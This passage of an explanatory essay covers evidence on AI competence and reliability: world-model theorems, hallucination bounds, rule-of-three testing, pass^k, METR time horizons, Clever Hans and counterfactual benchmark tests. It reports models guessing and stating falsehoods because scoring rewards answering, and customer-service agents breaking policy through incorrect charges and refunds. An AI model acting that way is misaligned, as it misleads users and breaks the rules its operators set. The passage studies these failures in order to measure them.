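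Checking also moves some of the need for understanding onto people. Someone has to know that multiplying the two factors is the right test, or that a positive laboratory result indicates the disease. Almost anyone can see how to check factoring, but deciding what to check in a contract or a course of treatment may take as much expertise as doing the work.

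## Theorems on when success requires a model of the world

The example of the mechanic leaves open how much a system must know about a domain to succeed in it. Some researchers have tried to answer this with proofs. They define success and a model of the world exactly, then ask whether a system could succeed without such a model. The definitions matter because people use "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term covers video generators, learned simulators and programs that predict physical systems, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a world model.

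### The good regulator theorem

The theorem in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) shows much less than the title suggests, although people often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem concerns a regulator that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible. Under several strong assumptions, such a regulator must respond to each state of the system in a fixed way rather than at random, and this fixed rule is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a "model".

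The rule can be trivial. Suppose the best way to keep the water in a tank steady is to leave a valve half open, whatever the level. This rule gives a fixed response to every state, so it counts as a model of the tank, although nobody could use it to predict the water level. John Wentworth discussed this weakness in 2021. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a theorem about models that do allow prediction.

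### Goals that take many steps

Their theorem is about an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other. At each step the agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a certain probability. For instance, a robot that reaches for a cup might grasp it with probability 0.7. These transition probabilities never change. In this setting, a world model is a list of estimates of these probabilities. Anyone with an accurate list could simulate the environment.

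The simplest goal is to reach a particular state. A longer goal is a chain of n sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, where n is the goal's depth. Goals can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues imagine a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine, through a fixed series of actions, or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely the repair is to work and how likely the robot is to find an engineer, so a robot that chooses well in many such cases must be sensitive to those odds.

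The agent does not have to be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, is measured against the best possible agent: on every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best agent's chance. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. Theorem 1 states that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

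|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0, the error bound for goals of depth 2 is about 0.71, which is useless because any guess between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the truth. The bound falls to 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. Longer goals tighten the bound even for poor agents. If δ is 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, but the bound at depth 5,001 is still about 0.03.

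The theorem requires much less knowledge of rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times P. An agent could meet the standard while treating a one-in-a-thousand outcome as impossible, which could matter a great deal if the outcome is a fatal drug reaction.

### Reading the probabilities off an agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the probabilities. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely the robot is to pick up the cup, and the true probability is 0.7. The observer gives the robot a goal with two options. It can press a left-hand button, then reach for the cup ten times and succeed at most k times, or it can press a right-hand button, then reach ten times and succeed more than k times. The robot has to make the same attempt each time, so it can't fail on purpose, and its first press commits it to one option.

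The chance of at most six successes in ten is 35%, so when k is 6 the best robot presses the right-hand button. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so when k is 7 it presses the left. The observer raises k one step at a time, sees the robot switch at 7, and calculates an estimate of (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at 70 and the estimate is (70 − 0.5)/100 = 0.695. With ten attempts, a robot with δ = 0.5 could first switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt adds two sub-goals and the button adds one.

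Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. Using goals of depth 50, the procedure recovered the transition probabilities with an average error of 0.157 from the least experienced agents and 0.034 from the most experienced. It worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which the theorem does not allow. But these agents already had explicit world models, because they estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with the estimates. The experiment is therefore evidence that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not that a network trained without one will acquire one.

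In the theorem, an agent contains a world model if someone could calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The agent's internal design makes no difference. A table that listed a good action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem too, much as Block's machine holds a conversation from a list. Someone with a model-based account of understanding would want more. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses its model for planning or anything else, and they disclaim "deeper epistemological claims" about what it knows.

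They also assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. A doctor sees symptoms and test results but not the disease, and a model given a contract has no access to what the parties said to each other beforehand. Zhu describes the more general case, in which an agent observes only part of the state and has to act on everything it has observed so far. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.

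The theorem is also hard to apply to a language model that answers questions. If the text so far is the state and writing a token is the action, the next state is always the old text plus the new token, so an accurate model of that environment is trivial. The hard part is knowing which answers are correct, but the theorem treats this as part of the goal, which the agent is given. The theorem is more informative about language models that operate systems that respond to their actions, such as computer networks or laboratory equipment. It also requires success on every goal up to a certain depth, which is a higher standard than most real systems meet. One network trained on taxi journeys gave mostly good directions even though its internal street map was badly distorted.

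### Goals one step away

The bound in Theorem 1 is uninformative for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove Theorem 2 separately for an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its first action. Even if this agent chooses optimally for every such goal, its choices do not rule out any value from 0 to 1 for any transition probability.

For a one-step goal, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. Suppose one button opens a door with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.4. The best agent presses the first. It would press the same button if the probabilities were 0.07 and 0.04, so we cannot tell from its choice which pair is correct. The proof uses the extreme case of an environment where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal there, so no pattern of choices can rule that environment out, whatever its probabilities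 are.

This theorem comes closest to proving that some narrow competence needs no world model. It covers perfect performance on a whole class of tasks, so a more sensitive test of the same kind would not reveal any failures. The agent still needs some knowledge, because its choices show that one action is at least as good as the others for a given goal. In an environment with 20 states, a goal could specify any of about a million sets of states, and a perfect agent needs a best action for each set from every starting state. That is a lot of knowledge, but not enough to simulate the environment. The theorem shows that agents trained on one-step goals could do without a world model, not that they will lack one.

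"Narrow" here refers to the horizon, meaning how far ahead the agent has to look, and not to the subject. A general-knowledge quiz has a short horizon if each answer is marked separately. Chess is a very narrow subject, but players have to think many moves ahead. A hospital that gives a model only one kind of document has narrowed the subject, but the length of the horizon depends on what the hospital counts as success. Copying a value from a report into a table takes one step. Renewing a prescription also takes one step if success means following the renewal rules, but not if it means keeping the patient's blood pressure down for a year.

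### Decisions under changed conditions

Even a one-step task can require a model of the world if the agent has to keep performing well when conditions change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as classifying a patient as high or low risk. The environment then changes, and the agent is told what has changed but gets no chance to practise.

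They give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To keep judging risk well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms, because correlations from the old ward are not enough. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients in the old ward had flu, and that 27 of those 30 and 7 of the other 70 had a fever. Of the 66 patients without a fever, 3 had flu, or about 5%. In the new ward, everyone has taken a drug that removes fever and does nothing else. If flu is as common as before, 30% of these patients have it, even though none has a fever. A program that treated flu as the cause of fever and took account of the drug would estimate 30%, while one that treated fever as the cause of flu would still estimate 5%. Both programs could fit the old ward's records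 perfectly, because those records do not show whether flu causes fever or fever causes flu.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes the best decision after every change in a large set, which includes forcing any variable to a fixed value, shifting its values, and random mixtures of such changes. They prove that for almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's decisions determine the full causal model of everything that affects how well it does. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best, the recovered probabilities have an error proportional to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after any of these changes.

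They discuss this under the heading "No competence without understanding", and by understanding they mean having learned a causal model. The theorem and Dennett's "competence without comprehension" can both be true, although the heading seems to contradict Dennett directly. The theorem is about competence that survives nearly every possible change, and the turtle hatchlings' competence fails near street lamps.

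No real system has to cope with every change in the theorem's list. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent able to cope with fewer changes would have learned part of the causal model, but they do not prove it. Their proof also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome through the environment. This assumption fits classifying a patient better than treating one. The theorem also does not cover some changes, such as the addition of a new variable like a severity scale. If a hospital keeps its template fixed and watches for changes, the theorem gives no reason to think that the hospital's model needs causal knowledge.

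Richens and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in the same environment. An agent can plan perfectly with transition probabilities that don't determine which of two simultaneous events causes the other, but it may need to know this when someone interferes with one of them.

### False statements and one-off facts

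For a language model that answers questions, the more pressing worry is that it will state something false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, relate how often a pretrained model produces falsehoods to how often it misjudges whether statements are valid. They assume the training text contains no errors, so the falsehoods cannot come from it.

They turn the model into a judge by using the probabilities it assigns. Suppose there are |V| valid statements and |E| plausible false ones. The model counts as judging a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|. Half the statements in the test are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in training text, and half are false ones picked at random. If j is the share that the model misjudges, then the share of false statements among those it generates is at least

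2j − |V|/|E| − c.

Here c measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates above the threshold and the share of training text those statements make up. Pretraining tends to make c small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down.

The model can misjudge a statement in two ways. It can rate a false statement as valid, which means it generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's generation error rate as to its test error rate. The model can also give a valid statement too little probability. If the model is calibrated, its low-rated statements receive the same total probability as they have in the training text. The valid statements among them can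 receive a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest goes to false statements.

A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid to wrong responses, is about 0.005. A perfectly calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the test statements must therefore give false birthdays at least 19% of the time.

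Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from text that states it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) linked falsehoods to facts that appear exactly once in the training data, and the 2025 paper extends the result to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of the 100 birds a birdwatcher has seen belong to species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, about 20% of birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays are not in the data, and a calibrated model will invent dates for them.

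The 20% is approximate, and the full theorem subtracts several corrections. For a perfectly calibrated model, these corrections reduce the minimum to about 18% with 100 million training examples and to less than 8% with one million.

Understanding would not prevent errors of this kind. Someone who knows everything about calendars and human biology still can't work out a stranger's birthday, though most people would admit they don't know it. Country capitals appear often in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

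Other errors arise because a model represents a task badly. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as four tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The question contained all the necessary information, as a report does when a model copies facts from it, and a better procedure was enough to fix the error.

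A short list of permitted answers weakens the main bound. If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", one is right and the other wrong, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound is uninformative unless the model judges worse than chance. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice. With two options, the error rate is at least the lowest misjudgement rate that any model of the same type could achieve. This minimum is zero if some model of that type could judge every case correctly. The theorem therefore allows perfect reliability in a narrow task whose answers follow a pattern the model can represent.

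The bounds apply only to calibrated models, so an uncalibrated system can avoid them. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, though on most accounts it understands no more than a pocket calculator.

Posttraining could move language models in this direction by teaching them to decline when they are unsure, but common scoring methods discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess with a 5% chance of being right averages 0.05 points, which is more than declining would score. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed score answers as simply right or wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum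 and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. Ideally, they would match the penalty to the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. In a narrow domain, these are largely known. A hospital that uses a model to fill in one kind of form can decide how many blank fields it would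 accept to avoid one wrong entry, and set the penalty accordingly.

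## What repeated trials can establish

A hospital can test whether a model can fill in one kind of form by running it on past reports and counting the mistakes, without proving anything about world models. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how many trials the hospital runs and where the cases come from.

### What an average score hides

Developers usually report a model's average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with known answers. Suppose someone runs models A and B ten times on each task in a 100-task benchmark, and both average 90%. Model A gets the same 90 tasks right every time and always gets the other 10 wrong. Model B gets every task right nine times out of ten.

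Two models can have the same average score even if model A fails the same tasks on every run and model B can fail any task on any run. A user of model A can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person, but running it again would only repeat its errors. Model B has no fixed set of tasks to hand over, but running it several times and comparing the answers would expose many of its errors. A user who has seen only the average score does not know which precaution to take.

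### Trials without a failure

A model that has made no mistakes in N independent trials may still have a failure rate above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of N clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large N, it is close to

p = 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean trials the limit is about 3%, and it takes about 3,000 clean trials to show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases. If one failure occurs along the way, the number needed rises to about 4,700. The same rule gives the limit of 0.75% for the 400 entries that Fink and colleagues checked without finding an error.

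Some industries need much lower error rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Establishing that rate through trials alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340 years of continuous flying by a thousand aircraft, so people also need evidence about how the system works. The agency requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

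The rule applies only to independent trials. If a hospital runs a model 30 times on each of 100 reports, it gets 3,000 results. But if the model always gives the same answer to the same report, the results count as only 100 independent trials, and the limit on the error rate for new reports is 3% rather than 0.1%. The count also starts again when a company replaces the model with a new version.

### Success on every repetition

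A model that succeeds at each task 95% of the time has only about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of completing 20 tasks in a row. To have a 95% chance of completing all 20, it would have to succeed at each one about 99.7% of the time. A process with a million steps would need a far lower error rate.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that measures repeated success. It tests customer-service agents, which are language models that can use software tools. A second language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order or change a flight. The agent has to follow the company's written policy while it looks up and changes records. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. *CAST* (2026), a later work on training such agents, describes the retail part of the benchmark in detail. That part has 115 tasks and 15 tools, seven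 of which can change records.

Yao and colleagues proposed a metric called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeded in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. For example, an agent with six successes in eight trials has a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%. A metric with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of the k attempts succeeds. It suits a user who can check every answer and throw away the bad ones, whereas pass^k suits a user who has to accept whatever the agent does.

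Comparing an agent's average success rate with its pass^k, the chance that it solves a task in all k trials, shows whether its successes are concentrated in certain tasks or spread across all of them. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 60%. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task has the same average, but its pass^8 is less than 2%. When Yao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, it succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%.

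Current models do much better than GPT-4o, but by the rule of three, even an agent that solved all 115 retail tasks could fail on up to 2.6% of new tasks of the same kind.

### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. Drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous, they divided reliability into four dimensions, which they measured with twelve metrics. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the instructions, a tool fails or data arrives in a different format. Predictability is how well its stated confidence predicts its success. Safety covers how often it breaks the rules of the task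 and how serious the consequences are.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. The full set has too many errors to establish a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

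Each agent attempted every task five times. Where they could, Rabanser and colleagues turned off the random choice of tokens, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and the load on the servers. If an agent succeeded on a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency for that task was

(2p − 1)².

Five successes in five trials score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric is meant to be independent of accuracy.

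To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user still cannot tell which results to check. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, which is how often an agent is more confident about a success than about a failure.

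Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose much less than accuracy, with the overall reliability score improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, although incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Their confidence generally became better at distinguishing successes from failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task still often failed it on another attempt, and small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded.

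The difference between the two benchmarks is some evidence that narrow tasks are easier to do reliably. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the more structured tasks in τ-bench may make consistent behaviour easier, but that other differences, such as difficulty, could explain the gap. Twenty-six tasks is a small sample, and they ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software.

Their result also depends on what they mean by reliability. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out accuracy, and they report safety separately so that good averages do not hide rare disasters. If reliability means the probability of a correct output on tasks like these, the models became more reliable, because their accuracy rose. The regularity that would let a user count on a particular attempt lagged behind. This regularity matters most when nobody reviews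 the result. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

### Time horizons at 50% and at 80%

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents uses a much lower standard than near-certain success. METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. In METR's first paper on the subject, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

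METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t,

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, a depends on the model's ability, and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5. The same curve also gives a horizon for any other success rate.

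In March 2025 the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Even so, a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails about half the time on tasks of that length.

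The horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, reported that METR's August 2025 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If the ratio is the same for the best models of November 2026, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to about 5 hours at 80%.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Putting GPT-5's two figures into the formula gives rough estimates of 4 minutes at 95% success and 30 seconds at 99%. METR expects horizons at these higher success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates, so the figures for today's models are probably many times longer. Even so, someone who needs 99% success should expect it only on tasks hundreds of times shorter than the published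 horizon.

Even these estimates may be too generous, because the true curve is not so simple. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for the models. Replacing a 25-minute task with a 5-minute one may therefore improve reliability very little.

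The horizons are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's earlier set of tasks contained few long ones. The rate of growth is better established. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for errors in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

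A user with one particular task might get much better results than the curve predicts. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needed only the tasks GPT-5 always completed could rely on it far more than a 50% horizon suggests. But six successes in six attempts are weak evidence about any single task, since they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. To show near-certain success, the user would have to run the model thousands of times on cases of that kind.

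### Cases unlike the ones in the test

METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely stated, and a program can score them. Much paid work lacks these features, and models do worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on internal work. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and that none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models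 that lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

The benchmark results may still be correct despite these gaps, because a success rate holds for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, and the employees' tasks came from somewhere else.

A hospital that samples its own reports avoids much of this problem, but it cannot sample future reports, so the generality problem returns for those. Suppose a model has extracted heart strain correctly from 3,000 reports, all of which gave it as a ratio. A second hospital starts sending reports on the same template, but its radiologists describe the strain in words. The model's record does not show whether the new reports count as similar to the old ones, because a model that looked only for the ratio would have produced the same record as one that could recognise heart strain in any wording.

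## Experiments that change the question and keep the principle

A researcher who suspects that a model looks only for the ratio can test this without waiting for reports from the second hospital. They can rewrite old reports to describe the heart strain in words and check whether the model still fills in the field correctly. This kind of experiment changes the features a shortcut would rely on but keeps whatever makes the answer right. Psychologists used the same design more than a century ago to test whether a horse could do arithmetic.

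### Clever Hans

In 1904 a Berlin horse called Hans became famous for answering questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Mr. von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to read, add, tell the date and name musical notes. Hans answered several other people too, so a trick by the owner seemed unlikely.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1907), compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. In one series, an experimenter showed the horse cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when only Hans could see the card. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer. Pfungst alternated the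 two kinds of trial, so fatigue could not explain the errors.

Pfungst then put large blinders on Hans. The horse was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he could not. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little without meaning to, and Hans stopped. The movement was so small that most onlookers never noticed it. Pfungst could get any number of taps he liked by making the movements on purpose.

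The horse Hans was highly reliable as long as the questioner knew the answer and stood in view. Nearly every demonstration met both conditions, so nobody noticed that his reliability depended on them, and more demonstrations of the same kind would only have made his record more impressive. The record was also useless in practice, because he was reliable only for people who already knew the answer.

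A language model's test score could also depend on a hidden condition, such as whether the training text contained the test questions or very similar ones. Pfungst's experiment was convincing because he changed only what the questioner knew. The sums were no harder, so a horse that could add would have done equally well in both kinds of trial. Experiments on language models rarely allow such a clean comparison.

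### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 11 familiar tasks with a rule changed in each. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. In base 9, 15 plus 24 is 40. The 5 and 4 make nine, which is written as 0 with 1 carried, and the 1, 2 and carried 1 make 4. The method is the same as in ordinary arithmetic, except that carrying starts at nine instead of ten.

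OpenAI's GPT-4 got all 1,000 sums right in base 10 but only 23.4% in base 9. To check that it had taken in the instruction to use base 9, Wu and colleagues asked it which number follows a given one, and it was right 90% of the time. GPT-4 also judged whether the first four moves of a chess game were legal. It was right 87.8% of the time with the normal starting position but only 53.6% with the knights and bishops swapped. Guessing would have scored 50%.

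GPT-4 added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This suggests that its success depended partly on how often it had seen each kind of sum. But when given 16 worked examples, GPT-4 got 88.4% of the base 9 sums right. It probably already had most of the ability it needed to add in base 9, but did not use it when given only the instruction. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and they found that models that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the changed ones.

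An accountant's program never has to add in base 9, and Wu and colleagues grant that a model limited to the usual rules would still be useful. In some narrow domains, though, the rules change from one document to the next. A contract might define "business day" to include Saturdays, and its reader has to apply that definition instead of the ordinary one.

Current models can be very good at following a new definition. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested this with prompts that gave a word a new meaning. On 1,244 questions, GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. Using a stated definition is easier than calculating in an unfamiliar base, so these scores do not show how the same models would do on all the tasks from 2023. The study also gave GPT-5.6 Terra questions about contracts without the definitions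 they depended on. In several examples it used the ordinary, broader meaning and answered wrongly, then answered correctly once it had the definition. A firm that sends a model single clauses without the definitions page should expect errors of this kind.

### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a benchmark of more than 8,000 primary school arithmetic problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each that took the same steps to solve. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Google's Gemma2-9B, for example, fell from 87% to 79.1%, and Microsoft's Phi-2 from 53% to 41.4%. GPT-4o hardly changed, scoring 95% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions.

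Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the original problems were in the training data. They concluded that the models were matching problems to ones from their training, without any genuine logical reasoning.

Critics questioned whether the drop was real. The 100 original problems are a small sample, and a score of 92% on them has a margin of error of up to about 5 points. Desi Ivanova and colleagues challenged the result on statistical grounds in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in an appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they prefer their own assumptions.

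Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models. After they accounted for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent trials, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder regardless of memorisation. In five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short program instead of a worked answer. Some small models of 2024 probably did rely on familiar wording or numbers, but the experiment does not support a general conclusion about language models.

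### A remark that makes no difference

Mirzadeh and colleagues got a much larger effect by adding an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1% on these problems, and o1-preview, the best of the 25 models, scored 77.4%.

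*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the problems with added remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 problems. The models' scores fell about as far as in the original study, but many of the new remarks were not clearly irrelevant. One problem about a basketball player's score added that three of the baskets had later been confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers, which a reader could reasonably take into account. GPT-5.5 then selected the 117 remarks that it judged truly irrelevant, such as a discount for a larger order than the one in the problem. On those problems, the scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

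The retest used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the smaller drop cannot be due to progress in that model. More likely, many of the remarks gave the models a reason to change the calculation. A weakness of this argument is that it relies on GPT-5.5 to identify the irrelevant remarks. If GPT-5.5 misreads the same remarks as the models under test, it will have removed the problems that would have exposed the fault. When Claude Opus did the sorting, it kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. This result reduces the worry, but nobody reports having people sort the remarks.

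Some errors from 2024 can't be excused by ambiguity either. In one problem, models had to work out what a boy called Liam should pay now for some school supplies, given their current prices and a remark that prices had been 10% lower last year. The correct total was $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

Real documents contain many such remarks. A radiologist may note that a scan a year ago showed a clot in the lung, and a model filling in the form for today's scan has to leave that clot out. A hospital could test whether a model does this by adding a sentence about an earlier scan to reports whose correct entries it already knows. A radiologist would first need to confirm that the added sentence doesn't change those entries.

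### None of the other answers

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice medical exam questions from a standard collection and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the right choice and approved 68 of the questions. The medical facts hadn't changed, so Bedi and colleagues reasoned that a model that had worked out the original answers from those facts should do equally well on the changed questions.

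All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers out of 68 to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had the smallest drops. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. With so few questions, the estimates are rough, and DeepSeek-R1's true drop could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

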